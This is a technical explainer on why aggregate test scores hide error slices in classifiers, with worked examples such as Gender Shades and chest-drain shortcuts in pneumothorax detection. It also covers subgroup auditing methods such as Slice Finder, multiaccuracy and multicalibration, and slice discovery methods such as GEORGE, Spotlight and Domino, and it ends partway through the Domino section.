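# Finding the groups of inputs a classifier gets wrong, and the limits of a fixed data distribution

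## What a test score measures and which errors it hides

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. One classifier might label a chest X-ray "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", and another might sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually judge a classifier by its error rate, the share of inputs it labels wrongly. They estimate that rate on a held-out test set, which contains labelled examples they kept out of training.

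A classifier can do well on an ordinary test and still fail on a recognisable kind of input, such as X-rays of untreated patients. Researchers have therefore trained other models, called auxiliary models, to find, describe or create inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An ordinary test score already shows a good deal about a classifier, and what auxiliary models add depends on what the score shows.

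### The guarantee behind a held-out test

The reasoning assumes that every example, whether in training, testing or later use, is drawn independently from one probability distribution over inputs and labels. Statisticians call such examples "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed, and a plainer name for the assumption is the "fixed-distribution assumption". Nobody has to know what the distribution is. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the usual formulation in learning theory, an "unknown but fixed" distribution over the possible inputs.

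Under this assumption a test works like an opinion poll. Each test example is a random draw on which the classifier is either right or wrong, and the share of wrong answers estimates the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far off the estimate can be. For n test examples and any margin t,

P(|observed error − true error| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

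Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 10,000, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.0136. So 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

That formula doesn't depend on the classifier, so the error bar is the same whether the classifier has a hundred parameters or a billion, and whether it was trained well or badly. Guarantees based on the training data are much harder to get. In *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging*, Sicilia, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out that the traditional bounds need many more examples than the network has parameters. For an ordinary image network with over 10 million parameters, such bounds come out above 100% error, which makes them uninformative. A newer family of bounds did far better on their skin-lesion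 images, but the plain Hoeffding bound on held-out data still did slightly better. However, the Hoeffding bound requires keeping some data out of training, and it doesn't help explain why a classifier works.

The 1.4-point error bar is conservative. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) notes that an interval computed directly from the binomial distribution is tighter for right-or-wrong outcomes. At an error rate near 4%, that interval is roughly 0.4 points either way. The guarantee also extends to many classifiers, because the error bar grows only with the logarithm of their number. For a thousand classifiers, all fixed before the test, the same 10,000 examples give an error bar of about 2.3 points that holds for all of them at once.

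The guarantee requires fresh test examples. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the Hoeffding rule does not automatically hold when the same sample is used to fit and evaluate a classifier. Repeated use of a test set is a subtler case of the same problem. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example that starts with many classifiers that guess at random, keeps those that happen to beat a coin flip on the test set, and combines them by majority vote. The vote scores better than chance on that test set, although its true error rate is exactly 50%.

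Reusing test sets seems to have done less damage in practice than the theory allows. Researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image benchmarks, following the original procedures. Every model did worse on the new images, but the models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. Hardt and Recht take the stable ranking as a sign that reuse had done little harm, and the drop in scores as a sign that a good score carries over only to more data from the same source.

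A large, fresh test set is probably the best way to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong over all inputs from one unchanging source.

### What the average conceals

A slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of all photographs of vintage cars in a large image collection. The prevalence of a slice is the share of inputs that belong to it. If 200 of 10,000 test images show vintage cars, the prevalence is 2%.

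Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes 200 of vintage cars, and a classifier gets 40% of those 200 wrong and 3% of the other 9,800. That makes 80 + 294 = 374 errors, an overall error rate of 3.74%. A second classifier that has a 3.74% error rate on every kind of image would get the same score. Hoeffding's inequality holds for both because it concerns only the average. If the first classifier mislabelled every vintage car, its overall error rate would rise only to 4.94%.

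The vintage cars are an error slice, a slice on which the classifier does clearly worse than average. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines an error slice more precisely, as one where performance is lower than it is outside the slice by more than a set margin. In the paper's experiments with trained models, that margin is 10 points of accuracy. The gap for the vintage cars is 37 points.

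How well do 200 images pin down the error rate on the slice itself? The same formula with n = 200 gives √(3.69 / 400), or about 9.6 percentage points. The true rate then lies somewhere between 30% and 50%, which is imprecise but nowhere near 3.74%. An error bar of 1.4 points for the slice would take 10,000 vintage cars, and at 2% prevalence that means collecting half a million images. Still, anyone who thought of checking vintage cars could have established the failure from the test set already in hand. (They would have to settle on the slice before looking at the errors. Two hundred images picked because the classifier got them wrong will show a high error rate whatever they depict.)

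### Gender classifiers and skin type

The best-known real case came from checking an attribute that the usual benchmarks had not labelled. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour. The error rates, in per cent, were:

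| Classifier | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The widest gap, IBM's, is 34.4 percentage points. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but 61% to 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have shown only part of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker faces, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. To check whether the African portraits were simply worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where picture quality was consistent. The pattern held, with error rates of at least 23.8% on darker-skinned women and at most 5.7% on any other group.

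Such a gap could go unnoticed if the group with the most errors was rare in the test set. IJB-A, a US government face benchmark of the time, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and 4.4% darker-skinned women. If IBM's classifier had kept its error rate for each group on IJB-A, its overall error would have been about 5%, compared with 12.1% on the parliamentarians.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies had responded by releasing new versions within seven months, and that error on darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the original audit had not covered, had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% on the same group. The pattern also appears in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), where two of three gender classifiers did worst on Black women, with accuracies between 32.5% and 58.5%, while the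 third was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every racial group. Those faces were AI-generated, so the figures are weaker evidence than results on photographs of real people, whose gender could be checked if a label were disputed.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Someone had reason to check skin type, but in the other standard case, a radiologist found the attribute by looking at mistakes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, where one of the labels is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the classifier missed were in images without a chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition.

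He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain". The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains appeared in 80% of the positive cases, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases. The classifier did worse on the cases that matter more medically, since a patient with a drain is already under treatment and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

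A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not define it, such as a chest drain in images of collapsed lungs. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) measured how far a classifier can come to depend on this shortcut. They selected training images so that three quarters of the collapsed lungs had a drain and three quarters of the other images did not. A standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and diagnosis agreed, but only 0.226 where they disagreed. An AUC of 0.226 means that in about 77% of pairs, an image with a drain and no collapsed lung scored higher than an image of a collapsed lung without a drain. The experiment was designed to bring out the shortcut, so the size of this effect should not be taken as typical. Kina and Petersen also found a milder dependence on drains in classifiers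 built on newer, large pretrained image models. They explain that ordinary training does nothing to discourage a classifier from using a drain that is visible and goes with the label.

A hidden slice can also explain a difference in performance between visible ones. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that chest drains are unevenly distributed between the sexes in two large X-ray collections, and that the difference in performance was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data by whether patients had a drain. Hospital records list a patient's sex but often omit the drain, which explained much of the gap.

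### Three causes of error slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published cases and sorted error slices by cause into rare subclasses, correlations with another feature, and noisy labels.

A rare subclass gives the classifier few examples to learn from. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture classifier that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. Classifiers do not always do worse on a rare subclass, though. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, images with metal hardware were only 11% of the abnormal cases, but a classifier did better on them than on average, presumably because metal is easy to see.

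The chest-drain case is an example of correlation. Eyuboglu and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a bird detector is trained on photographs where birds mostly appear against the sky and then reports birds in pictures of empty sky.

Noisy labels are wrong labels concentrated in one slice. In the bone and joint X-rays, 92% of the fractures were labeled "abnormal", but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were. The classifier's AUC on degenerative joint disease was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Noisy labels affect testing as well as training. If the same process produced the test labels, some of the apparent errors are cases in which the classifier is right and the label is wrong. The chest X-rays carry the same risk. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that their labels came from the text of radiology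 reports and were not checked against each image.

Some inputs are just hard to classify. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had listed this as a further cause, but the *Domino* scheme leaves it out. Their hip-fracture classifier caught 90% of the fractures that a radiologist described as subtle, and better labels would not make those fractures easier to see.

### Where to look

When the records contain the attribute that defines an error slice, a table of error rates is almost all you need to find it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes this as the standard approach in medicine and notes that it misses whatever the records leave out. Experts can fill some of these gaps. They can label the test set with a fuller list of subclasses, though this covers only the subclasses they think of. They can also look through the errors,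 as the radiologist did, but they have to spot the pattern themselves and may well miss a rare one.

A slice discovery method is an algorithm that searches for error slices that nobody has labelled in advance. Most of these methods for images use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs. Similar inputs have similar embeddings, so two photographs of racing cars lie closer to each other than to a photograph of a dashboard. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the simplest version on the pneumothorax images, clustering them by the classifier's own embeddings. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few. The same procedure separated almost nothing in the bone and joint X-rays.

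One possible reason is that training pushes a network to ignore differences irrelevant to its task, so its embedding may no longer contain the difference that matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* raises this possibility for clustering methods in general. A cross-modal embedding comes from a different model and places text and another kind of input in one space. In CLIP, a widely used example, the words "a photo of a racing car" lie near photographs of racing cars. *Domino* also uses this closeness to name the groups it finds.

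Names matter because people can do little with a slice if they can't tell what is in it. Coherence is the degree to which the members of a slice share one concept that a person can recognise. "Collapsed lungs without a drain" is highly coherent, while 200 images that share nothing except that the classifier got them wrong are not. But coherence only helps to judge a group after an algorithm has proposed it, and thirty yes-or-no attributes already give over a billion possible groups. Every method therefore has to restrict its search. It can look at subgroups defined by a simple rule, clusters of similar errors, failures that a language model can describe, or images outside the test set.

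## Auditors that search for every subgroup in a chosen class

An auditor can restrict the search by choosing a class of subgroups in advance, such as every combination of up to four recorded attributes, and checking the classifier on all of them. ("Subgroup", the term used in fairness research, means the same here as "slice".) The aim is a guarantee that covers every subgroup in the class, including those nobody would have thought to check individually.

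The class has to be large because a classifier can appear fair on every single attribute and still fail on a combination of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier that approves all Black men and white women and no one else. In a population split evenly by race and sex, it approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites a real dispute of this kind, in which five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system and the court refused to let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically.

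But the class can't contain every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that the inputs a classifier gets wrong also form a subgroup, so every imperfect classifier would fail the test.

### Searching the recorded attributes

When the data are a table of recorded attributes, an algorithm can search through combinations of attribute values. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool built to do this. A slice is defined by a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "country = Germany and sex = male". Numerical attributes such as age first have to be cut into ranges.

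Slice Finder starts with slices that have a single condition. It compares the classifier's average loss inside each slice with its average loss outside. The loss is a penalty that grows with the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. Slice Finder reports a slice if the difference is statistically significant and large compared with the usual spread of losses. It then adds a second condition to the slices it did not report, then a third, until it has as many slices as the user asked for. It tests larger slices first and corrects for the number of tests, because some slices will look bad by chance.

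Chung and colleagues tried this on census records of 30,000 people, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The top slice was the 14,065 married people. The next two were husbands and wives, followed by two groups of fewer than 100 people with particular capital gains. These slices are easy to understand, but the first covers nearly half the data, and the next two together contain almost the same people.

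Chung and colleagues also tried training a decision tree to separate the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. A tree divides the data into groups that don't overlap, so it can miss one of two overlapping slices. The researchers tested the methods by scrambling labels in some slices to create errors. The full search found these slices more accurately than the tree, which did better than clustering similar examples.

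Slice Finder never looks inside a slice it has already reported. This keeps the list short but can hide the worst group. In the *Gender Shades* audit, for example, a search that had already reported "women" would never reach darker-skinned women, who had a much higher error rate. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to the rule for this reason. Their algorithm gives each slice a score instead:

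score = w·(error in slice / overall error − 1) − (1 − w)·(n / size of slice − 1)

Here n is the number of examples, and the user chooses the weight w, which is above 0 and at most 1. If the records in the earlier example marked the 200 vintage cars among 10,000 images as vintage, SliceLine could score them as a slice. Their error rate of 40% is 10.7 times the overall rate of 3.74%, and the whole set is 50 times the size of the slice. With w = 0.95, the default in the SliceLine experiments, the score is 0.95 × 9.7 − 0.05 × 49, or about 6.8. With w = 0.5 it is about −19.7. SliceLine ignores any slice that scores zero or less, so the user's choice of w can determine whether it reports this one.

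SliceLine avoids most of the search by pruning. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove members, so the narrower slice can't have more members or more total errors than any slice it came from. SliceLine uses these limits to calculate the highest score that any narrower slice could reach. It drops the whole branch if that score is too low to enter the current top K, or if the slice has fallen below a minimum size, which was 1% of the data in most of the experiments. None of the dropped slices could have qualified, so the search still returns the true top K.

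Sagadeeva and Boehm ran SliceLine on a dataset with 192 million rows and about 76 million attribute values. Only 209 of those values were common enough to meet the minimum slice size, and searching combinations of up to six conditions took less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. The search cannot find slices below the minimum size. Strongly correlated attributes made the search harder, because even long combinations of conditions still produced large slices. On several datasets Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, so those results are exact only up to that number of conditions. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also prunes by minimum size, and uses p-values to decide which candidates to extend first.

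### Auditing as a learning problem

Checking combinations one by one works for short lists of conditions, but not for a class with infinitely many subgroups, such as all those defined by a weighted sum of attributes exceeding some threshold. The alternative is an auditor, a learning algorithm trained to predict where another model's predictions are off. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing for subgroup fairness is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory.

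Their proof covers differences in how often a classifier gives the positive answer and in its false positive rate, the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive. If a bank's classifier approves half of all applicants but 70% of a subgroup that makes up 20% of them, it must approve 45% of everyone else. A rule that guesses "approved" for members of the subgroup and "refused" for everyone else is then right for 70% of the members and 55% of the others, or 58% overall. In the same way, any subgroup with an unusual approval rate gives a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than a coin flip, and any such rule picks out a subgroup with an unusual approval rate. The argument for false positives is the same, applied only to the truly negative cases.

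Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that beats a coin flip whenever the class contains one that does so by a clear margin. ("Agnostic" means that nobody assumes any rule in the class fits the data well.) This problem is hard in the worst case. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every possible dataset, even for classes as simple as "and" combinations or weighted sums. The difficulty is computing time, so more data would not remove it. With d yes-or-no attributes, a sample proportional to d is enough to estimate the rates in all 2^d subgroups at once.

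Kearns and colleagues note that the equivalence holds for each data distribution separately, so a method that learns well on one distribution will also audit well on it. Ordinary methods such as boosting and regression often learn useful rules from real data even though learning is hard in the worst case, so they can often audit it too. The researchers used simple regression to look for subgroups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and found violations that checking single attributes would have missed.

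Hsu and colleagues note that regression isn't guaranteed to find a harmed subgroup when one exists, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't rule one out. They gave the first efficient algorithm with such a guarantee for a nontrivial class, but it requires normally distributed features and subgroups that lie on one side of a plane through the centre of the data. Every such subgroup contains half the population, so the result doesn't help with rare subgroups. They also proved that if the plane can lie anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, assuming that a certain problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. This holds even if the algorithm only has to determine whether a harmed subgroup exists.

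### Multiaccuracy and how to reach it

An auditor can also look directly for biased predictions and then correct them. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the positive label for input x, and let y(x) be the true label, 0 or 1. The difference f(x) − y(x) is the residual, which is positive where the prediction is too high and negative where it is too low. A test c gives each input a number between −1 and 1. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a classifier multiaccurate if

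E[c(x)·(f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α for every test c in the class.

The simplest test equals 1 inside a slice and 0 outside, so the expectation is the average residual in the slice multiplied by the slice's prevalence. With α = 0.005 and a prevalence of 10%, predictions in the slice can be at most 5 percentage points too high on average. If the class also contains the negative of this test, they can be at most 5 points too low on average.

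Multiaccuracy Boost is an algorithm that turns an existing classifier into a multiaccurate one. It needs only the classifier's outputs and a fairly small set of labelled examples:

1. Split the inputs into those that the original classifier labels negative (f(x) ≤ 1/2) and those that it labels positive. The two kinds of mistake may have different causes, so the auditor searches each part separately as well as the whole.
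2. In each of these three sets, fit the auditor to the residual. The result is a function h(x) that is high where predictions seem too high and low where they seem too low.
3. Compute the average of h(x)·(f(x) − y(x)) for each set and take the largest. If it is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise multiply f(x) by e^(−ηh(x)) in that set, where η is a small step size, rescale the result to a probability, and go back to step 2 with fresh examples.

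Every update lowers the classifier's average loss, so the process ends after a number of rounds that grows at most with 1/α². Kim and colleagues also proved a "do-no-harm" property. For any subgroup that the auditor checks and that has a prevalence of at least γ, the final error rate is at most 4α/γ plus three times the original rate. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.1, the 4α/γ term alone is 20 percentage points, so the bound would still allow a subgroup's error rate to rise substantially. They describe the bound as very pessimistic. They also tested the algorithm on faces, disease and income.

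| Data | Group | Error before (%) | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (LFW+a) | Women | 23.1 | 11.3 |
| | Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 |
| | Men | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Faces (parliamentarians) | All | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| | Darker-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 |
| | Darker-skinned men | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Disease (partly synthetic) | All | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| | Older women | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Income | All | 19.3 | 14.7 |
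| | White men | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| | Black women | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Kim and colleagues trained a network on more than 200,000 images of celebrities to label faces as male or female. It was 98.4% accurate on test images from the same collection. The auditor was a form of linear regression applied to embeddings from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and then reconstruct them. The auditor received no labels for race or skin colour.

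On LFW+a, a second collection of faces, 79% of them male, the error rate for women fell by half while the rate for men more than quadrupled. The overall error was 5.4% before the correction. Kim and colleagues report 4.1% after it, but their figures for men and women imply about 4.9%. New errors on men therefore offset much of the gain for women.

The results were better on the *Gender Shades* portraits of parliamentarians, where the groups are more balanced. The auditor used 855 portraits and the test used 415, of which about 90 showed darker-skinned women. Retraining the last two layers of the network on the same 855 portraits worked even better, with an error rate of 6.8% on darker-skinned women. But retraining requires access to the network's internals, which customers of a commercial product don't have. With very few labelled examples, Multiaccuracy Boost could do better than retraining.

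The disease experiment used real health records from 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, but Kim and colleagues invented the disease and generated its labels with a different formula for each of four groups by age and sex. Older women had the simplest formula and the highest error rate, probably because they were the smallest group, at 15% of the sample. The experiment shows that an auditor without access to age or sex can find a small group that follows its own pattern, but it isn't evidence about real diagnoses.

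In the income experiment, the auditor was a small decision tree fitted to data on 3,017 people, again without their race or sex. Error fell in all four groups defined by race and sex. Separate networks trained for each group on the same 3,017 people had an overall error of 19.7%, slightly higher than the original classifier's. Kim and colleagues concede that the original models may have been poorly trained, which would make them easier to improve.

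### What the bound promises for a slice

A classifier can be unbiased on a slice and still get much of it wrong, because predictions that are too high cancel those that are too low. Kim and colleagues therefore proved a bound on the error rate itself, which needs one more condition. Imagine an ideal test that equals +1 on the slice's negative inputs, −1 on its positive inputs and 0 outside the slice. Suppose the class contains a test c whose average distance from this ideal is at most τ. If the slice has a prevalence of at least γ and the classifier is multiaccurate, then

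error rate in the slice ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ.

The proof starts from the product of the ideal test and the residual, which equals |f(x) − y(x)| inside the slice and 0 outside. Using c in place of the ideal test changes the expectation of this product by at most τ, so the expectation with the ideal test is at most α + τ. Every misclassified input has |f(x) − y(x)| of at least 1/2, so the misclassified members of the slice make up at most a fraction 2(α + τ) of all inputs. Dividing by γ bounds their share of the slice.

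With α = τ = 0.005, the bound is 0.02/γ. It limits the error rate to 20% for a slice that makes up 10% of inputs. For the vintage cars, which make up 2% of inputs, the bound is 100%, and for a slice that makes up 1% it is 200%, so it doesn't limit the error rate in either case. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% on a slice that makes up 1% of inputs, α + τ would have to be at most 0.00025.

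In the general theory, the required number of labelled examples grows roughly with 1/α⁴, so halving α can take sixteen times as many. More examples don't reduce τ, which depends on which tests the class contains. Suppose c is 0 outside a slice with 10% prevalence and either +1 or −1 inside it. For τ to be 0.005, c must have the right sign on 97.5% of the slice, so the class must already contain a simple rule that labels the slice almost perfectly. The bound is useful when such a rule exists and the slice is common, but it gives little protection to the rare slices that an average score is most likely to hide.

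### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stronger requirement called multicalibration. Take any subgroup in the class and any predicted value v. Among the members whose prediction is v, the share with a positive label must be within α of v. (The formal definition makes an exception for a small fraction of members.)

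Multiaccuracy only requires the average prediction in a subgroup to match the average outcome. Suppose a model gives half the patients in a subgroup an 80% risk and the other half a 20% risk, while the true rates are 60% and 40% respectively. Both averages are 50%, so the model passes the multiaccuracy test. It fails multicalibration in both halves, and a doctor who acted on the individual risks would treat some patients too readily and others too late.

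Even multicalibration doesn't guarantee correct labels. A model that gives every patient in the slice a 50% risk would be calibrated on the slice as a whole. Multicalibration rules this out only if the class contains a subgroup that separates higher-risk patients from the others. Achieving multicalibration, like the audits of Kearns and colleagues, is as hard as weak agnostic learning. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that their algorithm can make any model multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

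Few inputs share exactly the same prediction, so checking every predicted value separately is impractical. The usual algorithms sort predictions into buckets and repeat this in every round. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that researchers commonly believe badly chosen settings then compound over the rounds. *MCGrad*, by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), avoids fixed buckets by giving the current prediction to a set of decision trees as an extra feature. The trees can then form groups such as "over 60 with a predicted risk above 0.7". The user lists the relevant features but doesn't have to define subgroups.

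Tax and colleagues compared this method with three others on 11 public datasets. It reduced their measure of multicalibration error by 56.1% on average across a large set of automatically generated groups, and it did best on 10 of the datasets. On hand-chosen groups, the average reduction was 54%, compared with 51% for a competing method that received those groups as input. They also applied the method to 120 models in use at Meta. Log loss, a standard measure of how good predicted probabilities are, improved for 88.7% of them.

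A model with good overall accuracy can still need such corrections. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), random forests were often more accurate than linear models but could be more biased on particular subgroups. Ye and Li also showed that the final guarantee extends to sums of the functions that the auditor can fit over many rounds, which can be a much richer class than the functions it fits in any one round. However, the overall loss can increase if the algorithm runs for too many rounds.

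### Subgroups outside the class or the sample

Some of the models at Meta got worse. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of these and found that most of the failures came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as drawing the training and test sets from clearly different populations. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration guarantees hold for the distribution that the audit sample came from, and some also hold under limited kinds of distribution shift. If a subgroup is absent from the audited distribution, auditing the sample cannot show how the classifier treats it.

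A subgroup can also be in the sample but outside the class the auditor searches. An audit of the chest X-rays by age and sex could not single out patients without a chest drain. An auditor that works on embeddings has a better chance, but only if the embedding retains the difference, and a classifier's own embedding may not. When Kim and colleagues compared three embeddings on the parliamentarians, the error rate for darker-skinned women after correction was 12.5% with the autoencoder's embedding, and 13.6% and 17.0% with two taken from the classifier.

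A richer class covers more subgroups, but searching it takes more data to avoid fitting noise. According to *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), practical studies commonly check a fixed collection of interpretable groups instead of searching an infinite class. Good results on those groups are weak evidence about subgroups outside the collection.

An auditor can find a subgroup that nobody can name. Even Slice Finder's lists of conditions are only as clear as the attributes they use. On credit card transactions with anonymised attributes, its top slice was a range of values of a variable called V14. An auditor that works on embeddings returns only a score for each input. Kim and colleagues looked at the portraits with the highest and lowest scores to interpret them. In the first round, the three highest-scoring portraits all showed women, and the lowest-scoring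 ones showed men in suits. In the second round, the highest-scoring portraits all showed dark-skinned women. Multiaccuracy Boost can correct the predictions without this interpretation.

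## Grouping a classifier's errors by similarity and naming the groups

Unlike an auditor, which scores each input, slice discovery methods return a group of inputs, usually as a set of images that a person can look through. Some also suggest a name for the group. The methods need no slice labels because they assume that inputs with similar embeddings have similar meanings. If that holds, mistakes with a common cause should lie close together, so an algorithm can look for areas where mistakes are dense.

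*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this in the classifier's own embedding, the numbers in the last layer before its output. The classifier's answer depends only on those numbers. If two kinds of car photograph had the same distribution of embeddings, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. So if it is less accurate on one kind, the two distributions must differ, and a larger gap in accuracy requires a larger difference.

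### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues defined the task formally. Each example has an input X, a label Y and hidden values S⁽¹⁾, …, S⁽ᵏ⁾, where S⁽ʲ⁾ is 1 if the example belongs to slice j and 0 otherwise. A domain expert would recognise each slice, and the classifier does clearly worse on it than on examples outside it. The training, validation and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution P(X, Y, S).

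A slice discovery method receives the trained classifier and a set of labelled examples, but not the values of S. It returns slicing functions ψ⁽¹⁾, ψ⁽²⁾ and so on, each of which says whether a given input and label belong to a proposed group. The method succeeds if, for every true slice u, it returns some function v such that

P(S⁽ᵘ⁾ = 1 | ψ⁽ᵛ⁾(X, Y) = 1) > β.

So at least one proposed group must consist mostly of members of the true slice, and the threshold β sets the minimum proportion. With β = 0.8, a group of 50 photographs that includes 45 vintage cars counts as a success, even if the data contains 200 vintage cars. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, object that such a group can be too narrow. A developer who sees only zebras with people may not realise that the classifier fails on all zebras.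 Their measure therefore also requires the proposed groups to cover most of the slice.

Researchers can check whether a method has found the true slices only if they already know them, so most benchmarks use classifiers with planted failures. The usual score, precision-at-10, is the share of a proposed group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, takes the classifier's embeddings for one class at a time, reduces them to a few dimensions and clusters them. Standard clustering algorithms tended to miss small clusters, which often held the rare kinds of input that the classifier got wrong. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones. It then retrains the classifier using the clusters as groups.

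GEORGE's most interesting result came from a public collection of skin images that a classifier sorted into benign and malignant. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, and GEORGE separated these from the rest without patch labels. In 70% of runs it also split the benign images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when images with patches were excluded, and 0.875 on the biopsy cases. The benign images with patches were very easy to recognise, which raised the overall figure.

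Clusters can reveal a problem even when they don't match the real groups accurately. Sohoni and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. It was 95.7% accurate overall but only 56.7% accurate on its worst cluster. That cluster exposed a serious failure but understated it, because the classifier's accuracy on blond men, its worst group, was 40.3%.

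d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for regions of high loss instead of dividing up all the data. Spotlight gives an example with embedding xᵢ the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ·‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ sets how narrow it is. An example at the centre has a weight of 1, and one far away has a weight of 0. The algorithm starts with a wide spotlight over the whole dataset, then moves and narrows it to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The weights must add up to at least a chosen minimum, typically 2% of the dataset for images, because otherwise the spotlight would close in on a few terrible mistakes. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses it has already covered and searches again.

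On a classifier that labelled faces as male or female, the first three spotlights found faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. On a classifier that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish. The classifier had learned from English sentences and consistently called the Spanish reviews negative. A list of the reviews with the highest loss would not have revealed this, because it consisted almost entirely of mislabelled reviews, such as a complaint about a "waste of money" recorded with four or five stars. The results on chest X-rays were weaker. Spotlight picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both were easy to spot among the individual images with the highest loss.

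### How Domino finds and names a slice

With GEORGE and Spotlight, people have to work out what the inputs in a group have in common. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, also names each group. It can do this because it uses a cross-modal embedding such as CLIP instead of the classifier's own.

After embedding the inputs, Domino fits a mixture model, a statistical model in which every example comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own size, its own typical embedding (with some spread around it), and its own frequencies of true labels and of predicted labels. For embeddings zᵢ, labels yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, Domino looks for the groups that maximise

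Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) · P(zᵢ | group j) · P(yᵢ | group j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | group j)^γ.

The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. With a high γ, the groups tend to contain a single type of error but may mix unrelated images. With a low γ, the images in a group look alike, but the classifier may do well on them.

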